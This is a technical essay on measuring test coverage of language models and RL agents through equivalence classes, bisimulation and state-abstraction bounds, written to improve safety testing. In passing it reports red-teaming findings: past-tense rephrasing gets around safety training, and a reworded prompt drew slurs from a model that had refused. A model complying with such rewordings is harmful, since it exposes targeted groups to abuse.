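# Measuring test coverage by the inputs a model treats alike

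## What it means for a test suite to cover a model's inputs

Software testers almost never run a program on every possible input. They choose a set of inputs, called the test suite, and judge how thorough it is by its coverage, which is the share of a list of targets that the suite reaches at least once. For ordinary code, the targets might be the program's statements or the kinds of input its specification mentions. For a neural network, such as a language model, there is no agreed list. One proposal is to derive the list from the network itself. The tester groups the inputs that the network treats alike, tries one or a few from each group, and considers the suite complete once it includes an input from every group.

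A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible prompts of just twenty tokens, and real prompts are much longer. Most of these are gibberish, but the sensible ones still outnumber the tests in any suite, and small differences among them matter. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a model will fail, because people use it in too many ways. For example, they report that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense can be enough to get around a model's safety training.

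Each test also costs money. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the cost of running recent models once through public benchmarks for software agents, which work on a task over many steps by reading files and running commands. One pass over the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935, depending on the model. The 517 tasks of SWE-bench Multimodal cost $2,270 for the most expensive model, or more than four dollars a task. A team pays again each time it changes the prompt or the model, perhaps dozens of times in a development cycle. These benchmarks measure skill, but a long agent run costs about the same when it tests for safety.

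A single question with a short answer takes far less compute, so grading makes up a larger share of the work. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a project that collects evaluation results in one format, assumes that using a second model to grade the answers adds 60 percent to the number of tokens. Automated graders also make mistakes. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) tried 1,836 reworded prompts on two commercial models. Their classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a model seemed to comply with a harmful request that it had refused in the original wording. Human reviewers checked all 312 and confirmed 19.

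Meanwhile, many of the prompts look like repeats. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, point out that language models wrote many of the available collections of harmful prompts, and that these collections tend to be redundant. *SafetyFlow* (2025), a system that automatically assembles a safety benchmark of more than 20,000 prompts, has a separate step for removing similar ones. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, review 119 papers on shrinking benchmarks.

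Most of that literature serves a different purpose from safety testing. A compressed benchmark succeeds if it costs less to run and its scores, or its ranking of models, come close to those of the full benchmark. Suppose a suite of 1,000 prompts contains three that produce dangerous answers. A subset of 100 that misses all three gives a failure rate of zero instead of 0.3 percent. That estimate is off by only 0.3 percentage points, but the subset omits every failure the safety tester was looking for. A safety tester needs some reason to believe that each prompt left out would have produced the same kind of result as a prompt left in.

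### Equivalence partitioning

Ordinary software testing has a standard way of supplying that reason, called equivalence partitioning. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the foundation curriculum of an international body that certifies testers, teaches the method. The tester divides the data into groups whose members the program should process in the same way, then tests one member of each group. The reasoning is that if one value exposes a defect, any other value from its group would have exposed it too.

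A function that prices museum tickets might take an age and return one of five results: free under 5, £6 from 5 to 15, £12 from 16 to 64, £8 from 65 up, and an error message for a negative number. Instead of trying every age, a tester can try one from each group, such as −3, 2, 10, 40 and 70. Each group is an equivalence class, a set of inputs that the tester treats as interchangeable. A partition divides all the inputs into classes so that each input belongs to exactly one. (ISTQB calls each group a partition, but the mathematical usage, followed here, causes less confusion.) Coverage is the number of classes the suite tests divided by the total number of classes, so a tester who forgets negative ages covers four out of five, or 80 percent. One partition is finer than another if it only splits the other's classes, for example by separating ages 16 and 17 from the rest of the adults.

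Suppose the programmer typed "65 or under" where the adult price should stop at 64. A visitor of exactly 65 pays £12 instead of £8. The test at 70 passes and coverage is 100 percent, but the tests miss the bug. The class "65 and over" is mixed, because one input in it fails and many pass. One test per class is enough only when every class is uniform, meaning that its members all pass or all fail.

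Testers know this mistake well, and the syllabus recommends extra tests at the edges of each class to catch it. Those tests require inputs that have an order, as ages do. Prompts have no such order, so nobody can identify the last prompt before a model switches from refusing to answering.

### The same words for a neural network

A language model's input is everything it receives before it responds, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, the user's latest message and, for an agent, the results from its tools. Its output is the text or action it produces. Models usually choose their output partly at random, so the same input can lead to a refusal on one run and compliance on the next. Most safety benchmarks run each prompt only once. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that this can make a model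 that fails occasionally look like one that never fails. Before claiming that two inputs produce the same output, a tester therefore has to decide whether "the output" means one answer or the distribution of answers over many runs.

The failure condition is the rule that decides whether an output is unacceptable. Sometimes it depends only on the output, as with a rule that no reply may contain a racial slur. Often it depends on the input as well, so one input may pass and another fail even though both lead to the same output. Cheng and Yan (2021), in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, use the example of a network that looks at camera images and signals whether there is a vehicle ahead. "No vehicle" is correct for an empty road but dangerous if there is a truck ahead, so their evaluation function takes both the input and the output. Similarly, a chat assistant's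 reply "Yes, that dose is safe" passes or fails depending on the dose.

People have to define the failure condition, because observing a model's behaviour doesn't show which behaviour is acceptable. Moshood and colleagues took theirs from system cards, the documents in which developers describe how their models behave, by asking what would count against each claim. If developers claim that a model refuses harmful requests, then an answer to such a request counts against the claim. But the paper also quotes a claim that models will occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts, and the same answer wouldn't be evidence against that claim.

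Between input and output lie the layers. A network passes its input through a stack of them, each a row of small units called neurons, and each neuron combines the numbers from the layer before, using its own weights, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, a paper on testing the networks that steer self-driving cars, write out the case of two layers:

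σ(θ₂ · σ(θ₁ · x))

Here x is the input, θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights, and σ is the nonlinear function. The first layer passes σ(θ₁ · x) to the second. This vector of activations, with one number per neuron, is a representation of the input. In a driving network, the early layers detect edges, the deeper ones identify stop signs and other cars, and the last gives the steering angle. A language model computes a vector like this at every layer for every token, so a tester who refers to a prompt's representation has to specify the layer and token position.

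### Where the classes come from

A tester can get classes of inputs from people, from a similarity measure independent of the model under test, or from the model itself.

The ticket classes came from a price list, which is a specification written by people. Safety testers seldom have anything so exact and tend to rely on a risk taxonomy, a list of kinds of harm. SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model ought to refuse, has 440 prompts in 44 categories, according to *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025). According to ISTQB, tests based on a specification do not depend on how the program works inside, so they remain useful when the program changes. Classes taken from a price list or a risk taxonomy share this advantage.

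But the list is either coarse or enormous. Cheng and Yan start with two attributes of a road scene, whether it is day or night and whether there is a vehicle, which make four classes. Fifty yes-or-no attributes would make more than 10^15. Having a prompt in every category also doesn't guarantee that every safety claim is tested. Moshood and colleagues found 29 safety claims in two system cards that a prompt could test, but the SORRY-Bench prompts they selected were relevant to only 17 of them.

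With an outside measure of similarity, the tester doesn't need the list. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, feed each prompt to a sentence-embedding model, a separate network that represents texts with similar meanings as nearby vectors. They cluster the prompts by the angles between these vectors and assume that all the prompts in a cluster have the same chance of success. Under that assumption, near-duplicates add little information beyond the first prompt. The method needs only the answers of the model under test, so it works without access to the model's internals.

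The weakness of using an embedding model to measure similarity is that it is a different network from the model under test. A change of wording that barely alters the embedding may have a large effect on the tested model. Moshood and colleagues give an example that is just as much a problem for a taxonomy. Claude Opus 4.8, a commercial model, refused a request for slurs against one ethnic group, then supplied slurs in all five runs when a reworded prompt named another group. A taxonomy would put both prompts in the same category, and an embedding model would probably place them close together too.

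A tester can also group inputs using the model under test, by its outputs, its internal activations or, for an agent, its estimates of future reward. Recent work on language models has mostly used activations. In *EffiEval*, Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025) choose test questions by the neurons they activate. In their illustration, three questions about network security activate overlapping sets of neurons and a question about law activates a separate set, so the law question and one security question make a better pair than two security questions. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to break activations down into thousands of features, each ideally standing for one concept, to find concepts that a benchmark seldom activates. Wei and colleagues find a few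 directions in the activations along which harmful prompts vary most, and measure coverage along those directions.

People group inputs by a model's features for several reasons. Bohacek and colleagues say that hand-made topic labels are coarse and hard to produce at scale, whereas their features come automatically. The grouping also follows the computation that produces the model's answer, and a change of wording that doesn't alter any activation cannot change the output. Finally, the features may capture distinctions that people did not think of. For example, one feature in the dictionary for a Llama model concerns an assistant keeping professional boundaries in role-play, which someone writing an arithmetic benchmark would not list as a topic.

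Each of these advantages has limits. Human judgement is still needed, because somebody has to choose the calibration set of harmful prompts that Wei and colleagues start from. The autoencoder of Bohacek and colleagues can reveal a gap only for a concept in its dictionary. Retraining a model also changes its activations, so the tester may have to recompute the classes derived from them.

The idea is older than chat assistants. Tian and colleagues reasoned that a driving network has too many possible inputs to test them all, so a tester should divide them into equivalence classes and pick one sample from each. They defined the classes using neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of inputs activates. They explicitly assumed that any inputs with "similar neuron coverage are part of the same equivalence class", meaning that the network behaves similarly on them. This can't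 be quite right as stated, because two images can each activate a third of the neurons without having any in common. Tian and colleagues presumably meant similar sets of neurons. Their approach also makes two larger assumptions, that a network behaves similarly on inputs that activate similar neurons, and that inputs on which it behaves similarly pass or fail together.

The ticket function shows how such an assumption can help a tester find one bug and miss another. Suppose the tester ignores the price list and draws the classes from the branches in the code. One branch, left over from an old promotion, lets eighteen-year-olds in free. This isn't in the price list, but the code puts age 18 in a class of its own, so the tester tries it and finds the bug. Another branch is the mistyped one, which puts age 65 with the adults. The tester tries that class at age 40, and the test passes. The tester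 misses the bug at 65 because the classes come from the code, which wrongly treats 65 like 40.

A neural network has activations instead of branches like those in the ticket function, but classes derived from the model can still either justify a smaller test suite or hide the failures the suite is meant to find. Under what conditions does each happen?

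## When one test can stand for a whole class of inputs

One test can stand for a whole class if the class is uniform. To see when a grouping drawn from a model guarantees this, let r be the rule that assigns each input x to its class r(x), and let f(x) be the model's output. Assume for now that the model is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output. Assume also that the output depends on nothing about the input except its class. In symbols, some function g satisfies

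f(x) = g(r(x))

for every input x.

Some failure conditions depend only on the output, such as the rule that no reply may contain a racial slur. If x and x′ belong to the same class, then r(x) = r(x′), so f(x) = f(x′). The two replies are the same text, so either both contain a slur or neither does. Under such a condition every class is uniform, so if one input from each class passes, all inputs pass.

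This argument works even if nobody can say what the members of a class have in common. Two different prompts rarely get exactly the same long reply, but a failure condition usually concerns one feature of the reply, such as whether it contains a slur or whether the model refused. The argument therefore only requires that feature to be the same for every member of the class. If it is the same for only 99 members in 100, testing one member proves nothing about any other.

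### When the correct output varies within a class

Many failure conditions also depend on the input. If one class holds all the images for which the vehicle detector outputs "no vehicle", it mixes empty roads with any trucks that the detector missed. A tester who happens to test an image of an empty road records a pass for the whole class.

For each input x, let A(x) be the set of acceptable outputs. The input passes if the model's output f(x) is in A(x). Members of a class share the same f(x), so one can pass while another fails only if their sets of acceptable outputs differ. If A(x) is the same for every member, the class is uniform and one test is enough.

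A class can also be uniform when A(x) varies, if the shared output is acceptable for every member or for none. For example, if only compliance with harmful requests counts as failure, every input in a class the model always refuses will pass, including any harmless requests. But a tester who hasn't yet seen the output can't count on this, so the safe course is to separate the inputs beforehand by what they require.

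That makes a second partition, from the specification. Crossing it with the model's partition produces cells of inputs that share both a model class and a requirement. All the inputs in a cell have the same output and the same set of acceptable outputs, so they all pass or all fail, and one test per cell is enough. Cheng and Yan's road-scene categories provide only the specification's partition. One of them records whether there really is a vehicle ahead, but the network may detect the vehicle in one daytime image and miss it in another.

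Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, prove a version of this for ordinary deterministic programs. They put inputs in the same program class if the program gives them the same output, and in the same specification class if the specification requires the same output. Inputs for which the program produces no output form their own class. A suite with one arbitrary input from each non-empty overlap between a program class and a specification class passes if and only if the program is correct.

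In the proof, a cell is matching if the actual output equals the required one, and mismatched otherwise. Every input in a mismatched cell fails. If a mismatched cell contained any inputs, the suite would include one of them and fail. So if the suite passes, all inputs lie in matching cells, and the program is correct. Conversely, a correct program passes the suite.

Hamlet and Taylor then use the theorem to criticize the method, calling this partition "in principle perfect but perfectly useless for testing". A program is correct exactly when its mismatched cells are empty, so a tester who already knows they are empty has no reason to run any tests. Trying inputs from the matching cells can't show whether the mismatched cells are empty. Their example is a program that classifies triangles by the lengths of their sides. Even if it correctly prints "equilateral" for sides of 5, 5 and 5, it might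 also print "equilateral" for an isosceles triangle, such as one with sides of 5, 5 and 6.

The objection applies fully when the inputs are all the prompts anyone could type. A safety tester worries about the mismatched cell of harmful requests that the model answers, and a tester who can pick a member of that cell has already found a failure. The objection is weaker when the tester has a fixed list of prompts and wants to run only some of them. Somebody can label every prompt on the list by what it requires. If the classes come from activations, the tester can compute them by passing each prompt through the network once, without generating or grading an answer, and so learn which cells contain prompts before running any tests. If the classes come from the outputs, the tester has to run the whole list to find them, and saves only grading work.

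### A thousand prompts in ten classes

Suppose a tester has 1,000 prompts, which the model's activations divide into ten classes of 100. In seven classes, every request is harmless and the model complies with all of them. In two, every request is harmful and the model refuses all of them. In the last class, the model complies with all 100 requests, but 3 are harmful and it should have refused them.

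| Suite | Tests | Chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts drawn at random from all 1,000 | 10 | 2.97% |
| One random prompt per class | 10 | 3% |
| One random prompt per class, after splitting each of the nine sound classes into ten | 91 | 3% |
| Prompts drawn at random from all 1,000 | 91 | 24.9% |
| One prompt per cell, after crossing the classes with "refusal required" | 11 | 100% |

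Testing one random prompt per class gives full coverage, but it finds a failure only if the prompt drawn from the last class is one of the 3 bad prompts in 100. If the tester instead draws ten prompts at random from the whole list, the chance of missing all three bad prompts is (990 × 989 × 988) / (1000 × 999 × 998), or 97.03 percent. Sampling by class therefore raises the chance of finding a failure from 2.97 percent to 3 percent.

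If the last class had been uniform, with all 100 of its requests harmful, any one of them would have revealed the problem, so one test per class would have been certain to find it. Ten random draws would have found it about 65 percent of the time. Hamlet and Taylor report the same ratio, 0.65, for ten equally likely classes and an overall failure rate of one in ten.

Making a partition finer does not help if it leaves the mixed class alone. Splitting each of the nine sound classes into ten raises the number of tests to 91, but 90 of those are in classes that contain no failures. The chance of finding a failure is still 3 percent, while 91 random draws would have a chance of almost 25 percent. Hamlet and Taylor point out more generally that the amount of information in a partition doesn't matter so long as one large class may still mix successes with failures.

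Dividing each class by whether the model should refuse the request splits only the last class, into 97 harmless requests and 3 harmful ones. There are then eleven cells, and testing one request from each is certain to include a harmful request that the model answers.

The eleventh test is unnecessary if the tester trusts the classes. A run on a harmless prompt from the last class shows that the model complies with prompts in that class, and three of them are labeled as requiring refusal, so the tester can conclude that the model fails on those three without running them. Hamlet and Taylor observed that perfect classes turn testing into proof in this way. Running the eleventh test is still sensible because it checks the assumption that the model treats all 100 prompts alike.

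The reduction in tests depends on the labels, which someone has to produce by reading 1,000 prompts. If the reader overlooks all three harmful prompts, they stay grouped with the harmless ones and the chance of finding a failure returns to 3 percent. If the reader spots only one of the three, a single test from the small cell still finds a failure. If the reader spots all three but also marks one harmless prompt as harmful, the small cell has four members, and a single test from it has a 75 percent chance of finding a failure.

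Certainty is also limited to the 1,000 prompts. If the list had left out the three harmful ones, all ten classes would be uniform and the suite would pass. The model would still comply with those three requests if a user typed them.

### Pairs that need incompatible outputs

A tester can also use a class to show, without running the model, that it fails on some input. Suppose x and x′ are in the same class, and no output is acceptable for both. A deterministic model whose output depends only on the class gives both inputs the same output y, so it must fail on at least one of them. A single run on either input gives y, and comparing y with A(x) and A(x′), the sets of acceptable outputs, shows whether the model fails on x, x′ or both.

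In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) define pairs of images that a classifier treats alike but that have different correct labels. They assume an oracle, such as a human judge, that gives the correct label for any image. If the oracle labels two images differently but both produce the same activations at some layer, the same final scores, or only the same chosen label, they call the second image an invariance-based adversarial example. In a classifier that passes each layer's activations to the next, identical activations at one layer produce identical activations at every later layer, and so the same answer. A tester of a language model would normally have to match the activations at every token position, because later layers combine information from all of them.

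Jacobsen and colleagues contrast these pairs with the more familiar kind of adversarial example, in which a change that doesn't matter to the task changes the classifier's answer. They point out that the same failing image can be an example of both, depending on the image it is compared with. For example, the vehicle detector might miss a truck in one picture but detect it in a similar one. Those two pictures have the same correct answer but get different outputs. The picture with the missed truck also gets the same output as a picture of an empty road, although their correct answers differ. If the classes follow the detector's answers, the missed truck is in the same class as the empty road. A suite containing only the detected truck and the empty road then covers both classes and passes, so it doesn't reveal the failure even though it includes a truck.

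Image labels are convenient because each image has only one correct label, so no single label is correct for two images with different labels. Requests to a chat assistant often have several acceptable replies. Suppose two users ask whether a dose is safe, and one dose is safe while the other is dangerous. If only a correct yes or no is acceptable, a model that treats the questions alike must get one wrong. If "Please ask a pharmacist" is acceptable for both, the model might answer both acceptably.

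Harmful and harmless requests in the same class are incompatible if the failure condition counts needless refusals as well as harmful compliance. If it counts only harmful compliance, the model can pass by refusing everything in the class, so the tester must know that the model complies before concluding that it fails. A model can also be unsafe without an incompatible pair, since it may comply with every request in a class made up entirely of harmful ones.

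### When the output is random

When a model's output is partly random, the members of a class can share only a distribution of outputs. Let q(y | c) be the probability of output y for every member of class c. For an input x in that class, the probability of failure is the total probability of the unacceptable outputs:

P(failure on x) = the sum of q(y | c) over all y not in A(x)

If all members of the class also have the same acceptable outputs, this sum is the same for each of them. The class then has a single failure rate, so one input can still stand for all the others. If two members' output distributions are only close, so that the probability of any set of outputs differs by at most one percentage point, their failure rates also differ by at most one point.

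However, a single run can't represent how the model responds to an input. If the model complies with each of the three harmful prompts 5 percent of the time, running one of them once gives a tester a 5 percent chance of seeing the failure. The chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which first reaches 95 percent at 59 runs. The chance is the same whether the tester runs one prompt 59 times or spreads the runs over all three.

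A tester can also define failure by the rate of unacceptable replies, for example as more than one per 1,000 runs. Every cell is then uniform in the original sense, because either all its members exceed the limit or none do. The tester still has to estimate the rate from a limited number of runs.

The result about incompatible pairs also holds for models with random outputs. Suppose a model has the same output distribution on x and x′, and no output is acceptable for both. The two sets of acceptable outputs don't overlap, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. The two failure probabilities therefore add up to at least 1, and the model fails on at least one of the inputs at least half the time, though a single run can miss the failure.

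### Reliable tests and revealing subdomains

Goodenough and Gerhart set out the general argument in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), proving that a properly constructed test can show that a program has no errors. Using such a test in practice depends on showing that it is reliable. *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing* (Bougé, 1985) restates their requirements in formal logic. The requirements apply to a criterion, a rule for deciding whether a suite is adequate, such as "at least one input from every class".

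A criterion is reliable if the test suites that meet it either all pass or all fail. It is valid if, whenever the program fails on some input, at least one suite that meets the criterion fails. When a criterion has both properties, a single passing suite that meets it proves the program correct. Reliability means that every other suite that meets the criterion also passes, and validity means that at least one would fail if the program failed on any input, so the program must be correct on all of them.

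The criterion of one test per class is always valid, because a tester can choose any failing input to represent its class. Only the criterion's reliability can vary. It is unreliable in the museum-ticket example, because a suite that tries age 70 passes and a suite that tries age 65 fails. If every class is uniform, the criterion is reliable, because replacing one representative with another can't change a verdict.

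A criterion can also be reliable only because the program has a bug. Suppose the program fails on every input in one class and on only some inputs in another. Every adequate suite then fails, so the suites agree. Once a programmer fixes the failures in the first class, some suites may pass while others fail on inputs from the second. The criterion is then unreliable, although the classes haven't changed.

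Weyuker and Ostrand showed that, for any given program, every criterion is reliable, valid or both, as Zhu, Hall and May recount in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997). If a criterion isn't valid, the program has a failure that no adequate suite detects, so all the adequate suites pass, which makes the criterion reliable. A rule to test only ages 20 and 40 is reliable in this way, but it never finds the bug at 65. The paper also reports Howden's 1976 result that no computable criterion satisfies both requirements, after which researchers turned to approximations that testers could use.

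*Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains* (Weyuker and Ostrand, 1980) added the idea of a revealing subdomain to the theory. Hamlet and Taylor explain it as the same thing as a uniform class. Bougé treats uniformity as an assumption the tester makes before testing. Without some such assumption, a finite number of results can't support a conclusion about infinitely many inputs. The assumption concerns the program and its specification, so choosing better test inputs can't make it true.

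Hamlet and Taylor say that Weyuker and Ostrand constructed these subdomains by crossing classes from the specification with classes of inputs that follow the same path through the program. Richardson and Clarke did the same in *A Partition Analysis Method to Increase Program Reliability* (1981). They used symbolic evaluation, which works out a program's behaviour with symbols in place of particular values, to find groups of inputs that both the specification and the program treat uniformly. Goodenough and Gerhart had already combined conditions from the specification and the program, so the practice is as old as the theory.

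Inputs that follow the same path through a program can still produce different outputs. Suppose a program should square a whole number but doubles it instead. Every input follows the same path, and the specification applies the same rule to every input, so grouping inputs by both path and rule produces a single class. The program passes on 0 and 2 and fails on every other number. The proof for cells doesn't apply because both the actual output and the required output vary within the class. Neuron coverage has a similar weakness, since two road images can activate the same neurons by different amounts and produce different steering angles.

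Test results can disprove the assumption that a model treats all inputs in a class alike, but only if the suite includes at least two inputs from that class. Under Cheng and Yan's definition of "believed equivalence", any two tests in the same class must have the same evaluation, and the equivalence holds only until a new test in the class has a different one. A suite with one test per class satisfies this definition automatically, because it has no two tests from the same class to compare.

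## Bisimulation and state abstraction for agents that act over time

An agent's actions affect the situations it faces next. A driving agent can choose a reasonable lane and, ten seconds later, reach a junction it can't handle. So one situation can stand in for another only if the agent does the same thing in both and what happens afterwards also matches. Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, has a theory of when what happens afterwards matches.

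The theory describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each state and action. The probabilities do not depend on how the agent reached the current state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a state s under a policy, V(s), is the expected sum of future rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. Q(s, a) is the same sum for an agent that takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. V* and Q* are these quantities for the best possible policy.

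Once the policy is fixed, the agent and its environment form a chain in which each state leads to others with set probabilities. A test is an episode, or one run of the chain from a chosen starting state.

### Bisimulation and partition refinement

Bisimulation groups states that have the same rewards and the same kinds of successors. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper they first presented in 2004, give the definition that Givan, Dean and Greig settled on in 2003. Two states s and s′ belong to the same class if, for every action a and every class C,

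r(s, a) = r(s′, a) and P(C | s, a) = P(C | s′, a)

Here r is the reward and P(C | s, a) is the probability of moving from s into class C after action a. The two states may lead to different states, as long as they lead to each class with the same probability.

The definition is circular because the condition for being in a class refers to the classes themselves. Partition refinement avoids this by starting with all states in one class and separating those with different rewards. It then splits any class whose members have different probabilities of moving to some class. A split can expose further differences, so the procedure repeats until nothing changes. The result is the coarsest partition that satisfies the definition, and finding it takes on the order of |A||S|³ operations for |A| actions and |S| states.

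Take a chain with six states. A1 always leads to B1, and A2 always leads to B2. B1 always leads to G, where the agent has reached its goal. B2 leads to G with probability 0.98 and to H, a collision, with probability 0.02. The reward function leaves out collisions by mistake, so G and H both give a reward of 1. The other four states give 0. Once the agent reaches G or H, it stays there.

| Step | Labels record reward only | Labels record reward and collision |
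|---|---|---|
| Group by label | {A1, A2, B1, B2} {G, H} | {A1, A2, B1, B2} {G} {H} |
| Split by next class | {A1, A2} {B1, B2} {G, H} | {A1, A2} {B1} {B2} {G} {H} |
| Split again | No change | {A1} {A2} {B1} {B2} {G} {H} |

With reward as the only label, B1 and B2 both move to the class {G, H} with certainty, so the procedure keeps them in one class and stops at three classes. One episode from A1 visits all three, so coverage is 100 percent and the test passes, although an agent that starts in A2 collides in one episode out of fifty. Repeating the test from A1 would never produce a collision. From A2, a tester would need 149 episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing one.

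The collision label separates G from H, which separates B1 from B2, which separates A1 from A2. Each of the six states is now in its own class, so the tester has lost the whole reduction, but any reduction in this chain would have hidden the collision.

Two starting states in the same bisimulation class have the same probability of producing any given sequence of labels, but bisimulation preserves only what those labels record. If a tester can express the failure condition in the labels, both states have the same failure rate, and either can represent the other in the sense of the previous section. This includes failures that depend on order, such as entering a junction before checking the mirror, as long as the labels mark both events. The tester can choose the labels, because the algorithm in Dean and Givan's *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (1997) computes the coarsest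 suitable refinement of any starting partition, such as one that separates collisions from everything else.

Bisimulation may split states more finely than this purpose requires. Castro and Panangaden compare it with trace equivalence in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. Trace equivalence requires only that two states produce the same probabilities of observation sequences for any given sequence of actions. They show that the relationship between the two depends on how much of the state is observable.

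The six states describe the agent and the environment together. The original definition covers only the environment, so two states are bisimilar if each action would have the same results in both, regardless of which action the agent would take. Two road scenes that differ only in the colour of the car ahead are bisimilar in this sense, because braking works equally well in both. But an agent that brakes for red cars and not for white ones will crash in only one of them. A tester who wants to merge the scenes has to include the agent's policy in the chain first.

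### Coarser groupings and what they lose

A state abstraction is a rule that maps many states to one abstract state, so each abstract state is an equivalence class of states. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, ordered five kinds of state abstraction. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, lists them as follows, from finest to coarsest.

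| Abstraction | Merged states have the same | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance | Rewards, and probabilities of moving to each class, for every action | The workings of the task, as far as reward is concerned |
| Q^π-irrelevance | Q-values for every action under every policy | How good any policy is |
| Q*-irrelevance | Optimal Q-values for every action | How good each action is if the agent acts optimally afterwards |
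| a*-irrelevance | Best action and its value | The best action and what it is worth |
| π*-irrelevance | Best action | The best action only |

Bisimulation is the finest of the five, as *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) points out. Any grouping that satisfies one row also satisfies every row below it. Li and colleagues proved that, for any of the first four, the best policy for the merged task is also optimal in the original. The last offers no such guarantee. An optimal policy still needs only one action per class, but the merged states may have very different values, and an agent that plans with their average can choose the wrong action.

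When reward is the only label in the six-state chain, even the finest of the five abstractions merges A1 with A2. The other four allow the same merger, so none of the five would reveal the collision.

Adding the collision to the reward fixes the problem for bisimulation but not necessarily for the rows below. Suppose H now gives a reward of 0 instead of 1, and only the reward on arrival counts. B2 then has an average reward of 0.98. Suppose another state, B3, always leads to a slow, safe finish with a reward of 0.98. Because a Q-value is an average, B2 and B3 have the same Q-value, so Q*-irrelevance allows them to share a class, even though B2 leads to a collision 2 percent of the time and B3 never does. Bisimulation keeps them apart because they lead to states with different rewards.

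The coarsest abstraction loses more information. Braking may be the best action both for a car fifty metres from an obstacle and for a car five metres from it, so the abstraction would treat them alike even though only the farther car can stop in time.

Three of the five also describe an optimal agent rather than the one being tested. A faulty agent's behaviour differs from the optimal policy in exactly the places a tester cares about. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) observes that Li and colleagues' conditions are for learning an optimal policy, and introduces separate ones for evaluating a given policy, which is closer to the tester's problem.

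### Almost the same

Ferns and colleagues note that the probabilities in a model usually come from experiments or estimates, so if states must match exactly, a tiny error can separate two that ought to be together. If B1's collision probability were 0.0199 and B2's were 0.02, bisimulation with a collision label would put them in different classes.

Their remedy is a distance between states, a bisimulation metric, that is zero exactly when the states are bisimilar and grows smoothly as they diverge:

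d(s, s′) = the maximum over actions a of [ c_R · |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + c_T · T(s, s′, a) ]

The first term compares the immediate rewards of the two states, and T compares where the states lead. T is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn the next-state distribution of s into that of s′. Since d appears on both sides of the formula, the computation starts with all distances at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until they converge. The constants c_R and c_T weight the two terms and add up to at most 1. A natural choice is c_T = γ and c_R = 1 − γ.

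With γ = 0.9 and the collision label counted as a difference of 1 in the reward term, the distance between G and H in the six-state chain is 1, because they differ at every later step. Turning B1's successor distribution into B2's means moving 0.02 of the probability from G to H, so B1 and B2 are 0.9 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.018 apart. A1 and A2 are one step earlier in the chain, so they are 0.9 × 0.018 = 0.0162 apart. A tester who merges states closer than 0.02 therefore groups the safe start with the one that causes collisions again. A small distance means that failure rates are close, but one can be zero while the other is not. For a serious harm, the main purpose of the test may be to distinguish a failure rate of zero from one in fifty.

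Discounting makes this worse for failures that take a long time to develop. If fifty uneventful steps came before A1 and A2, the distance between the two starting states would fall below 0.0001, while the chance of a collision would still be 2 percent for one and zero for the other. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) defines distances that need no discount, using a two-player game on a pair of states. The challenger picks one of the states and an action that might expose a difference. The matcher answers with an action from the other state and decides how to pair up the possible next states. The challenger scores the difference in reward, and play moves to a new pair. The distance is the challenger's total score when both play optimally. Without a discount this total can be infinite, and much of the paper is about when it stays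 finite.

Zurek and colleagues also review metrics for one fixed policy, which leave out the maximum over actions. They call the versions that take this maximum overly pessimistic for evaluating a particular policy. Testers evaluate a particular policy, so the fixed-policy metrics suit them better, and these metrics also take less computation.

The method of Ferns and colleagues is slow, taking time proportional to at least the fourth power of the number of states. For a thousand states, that is a trillion operations, before counting actions and repetitions. A driving simulator has far more than a thousand states, and nobody has a table of its transition probabilities. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) extends the definition to continuous quantities such as speed, but doesn't make those probabilities easier to get.

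#### What the value-loss bounds promise

How much harm can approximate merging do? Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, answered this for an agent that solves the merged task and then uses that solution in the original. The loss is V*(s) minus the value the agent actually gets from s. Abel's thesis restates the bounds and adds one for buckets. With rewards between 0 and 1, they are:

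| Condition on merged states | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| Optimal Q-values differ by at most ε for every action | 2ε / (1 − γ)² |
| Rewards differ by at most ε_R, and probabilities of moving to each class by at most ε_T | (2ε_R + 2γε_T(N − 1)) / (1 − γ)² |
| Each Q-value, as a share of the sum over actions, differs by at most ε | 2ε(m/(1 − γ) + k) / (1 − γ)² |
| The same, with e^Q in place of Q | 2ε(m/(1 − γ) + εk + k) / (1 − γ)² |
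| Optimal Q-values fall in the same bucket of width d for every action | 2d / (1 − γ)² |

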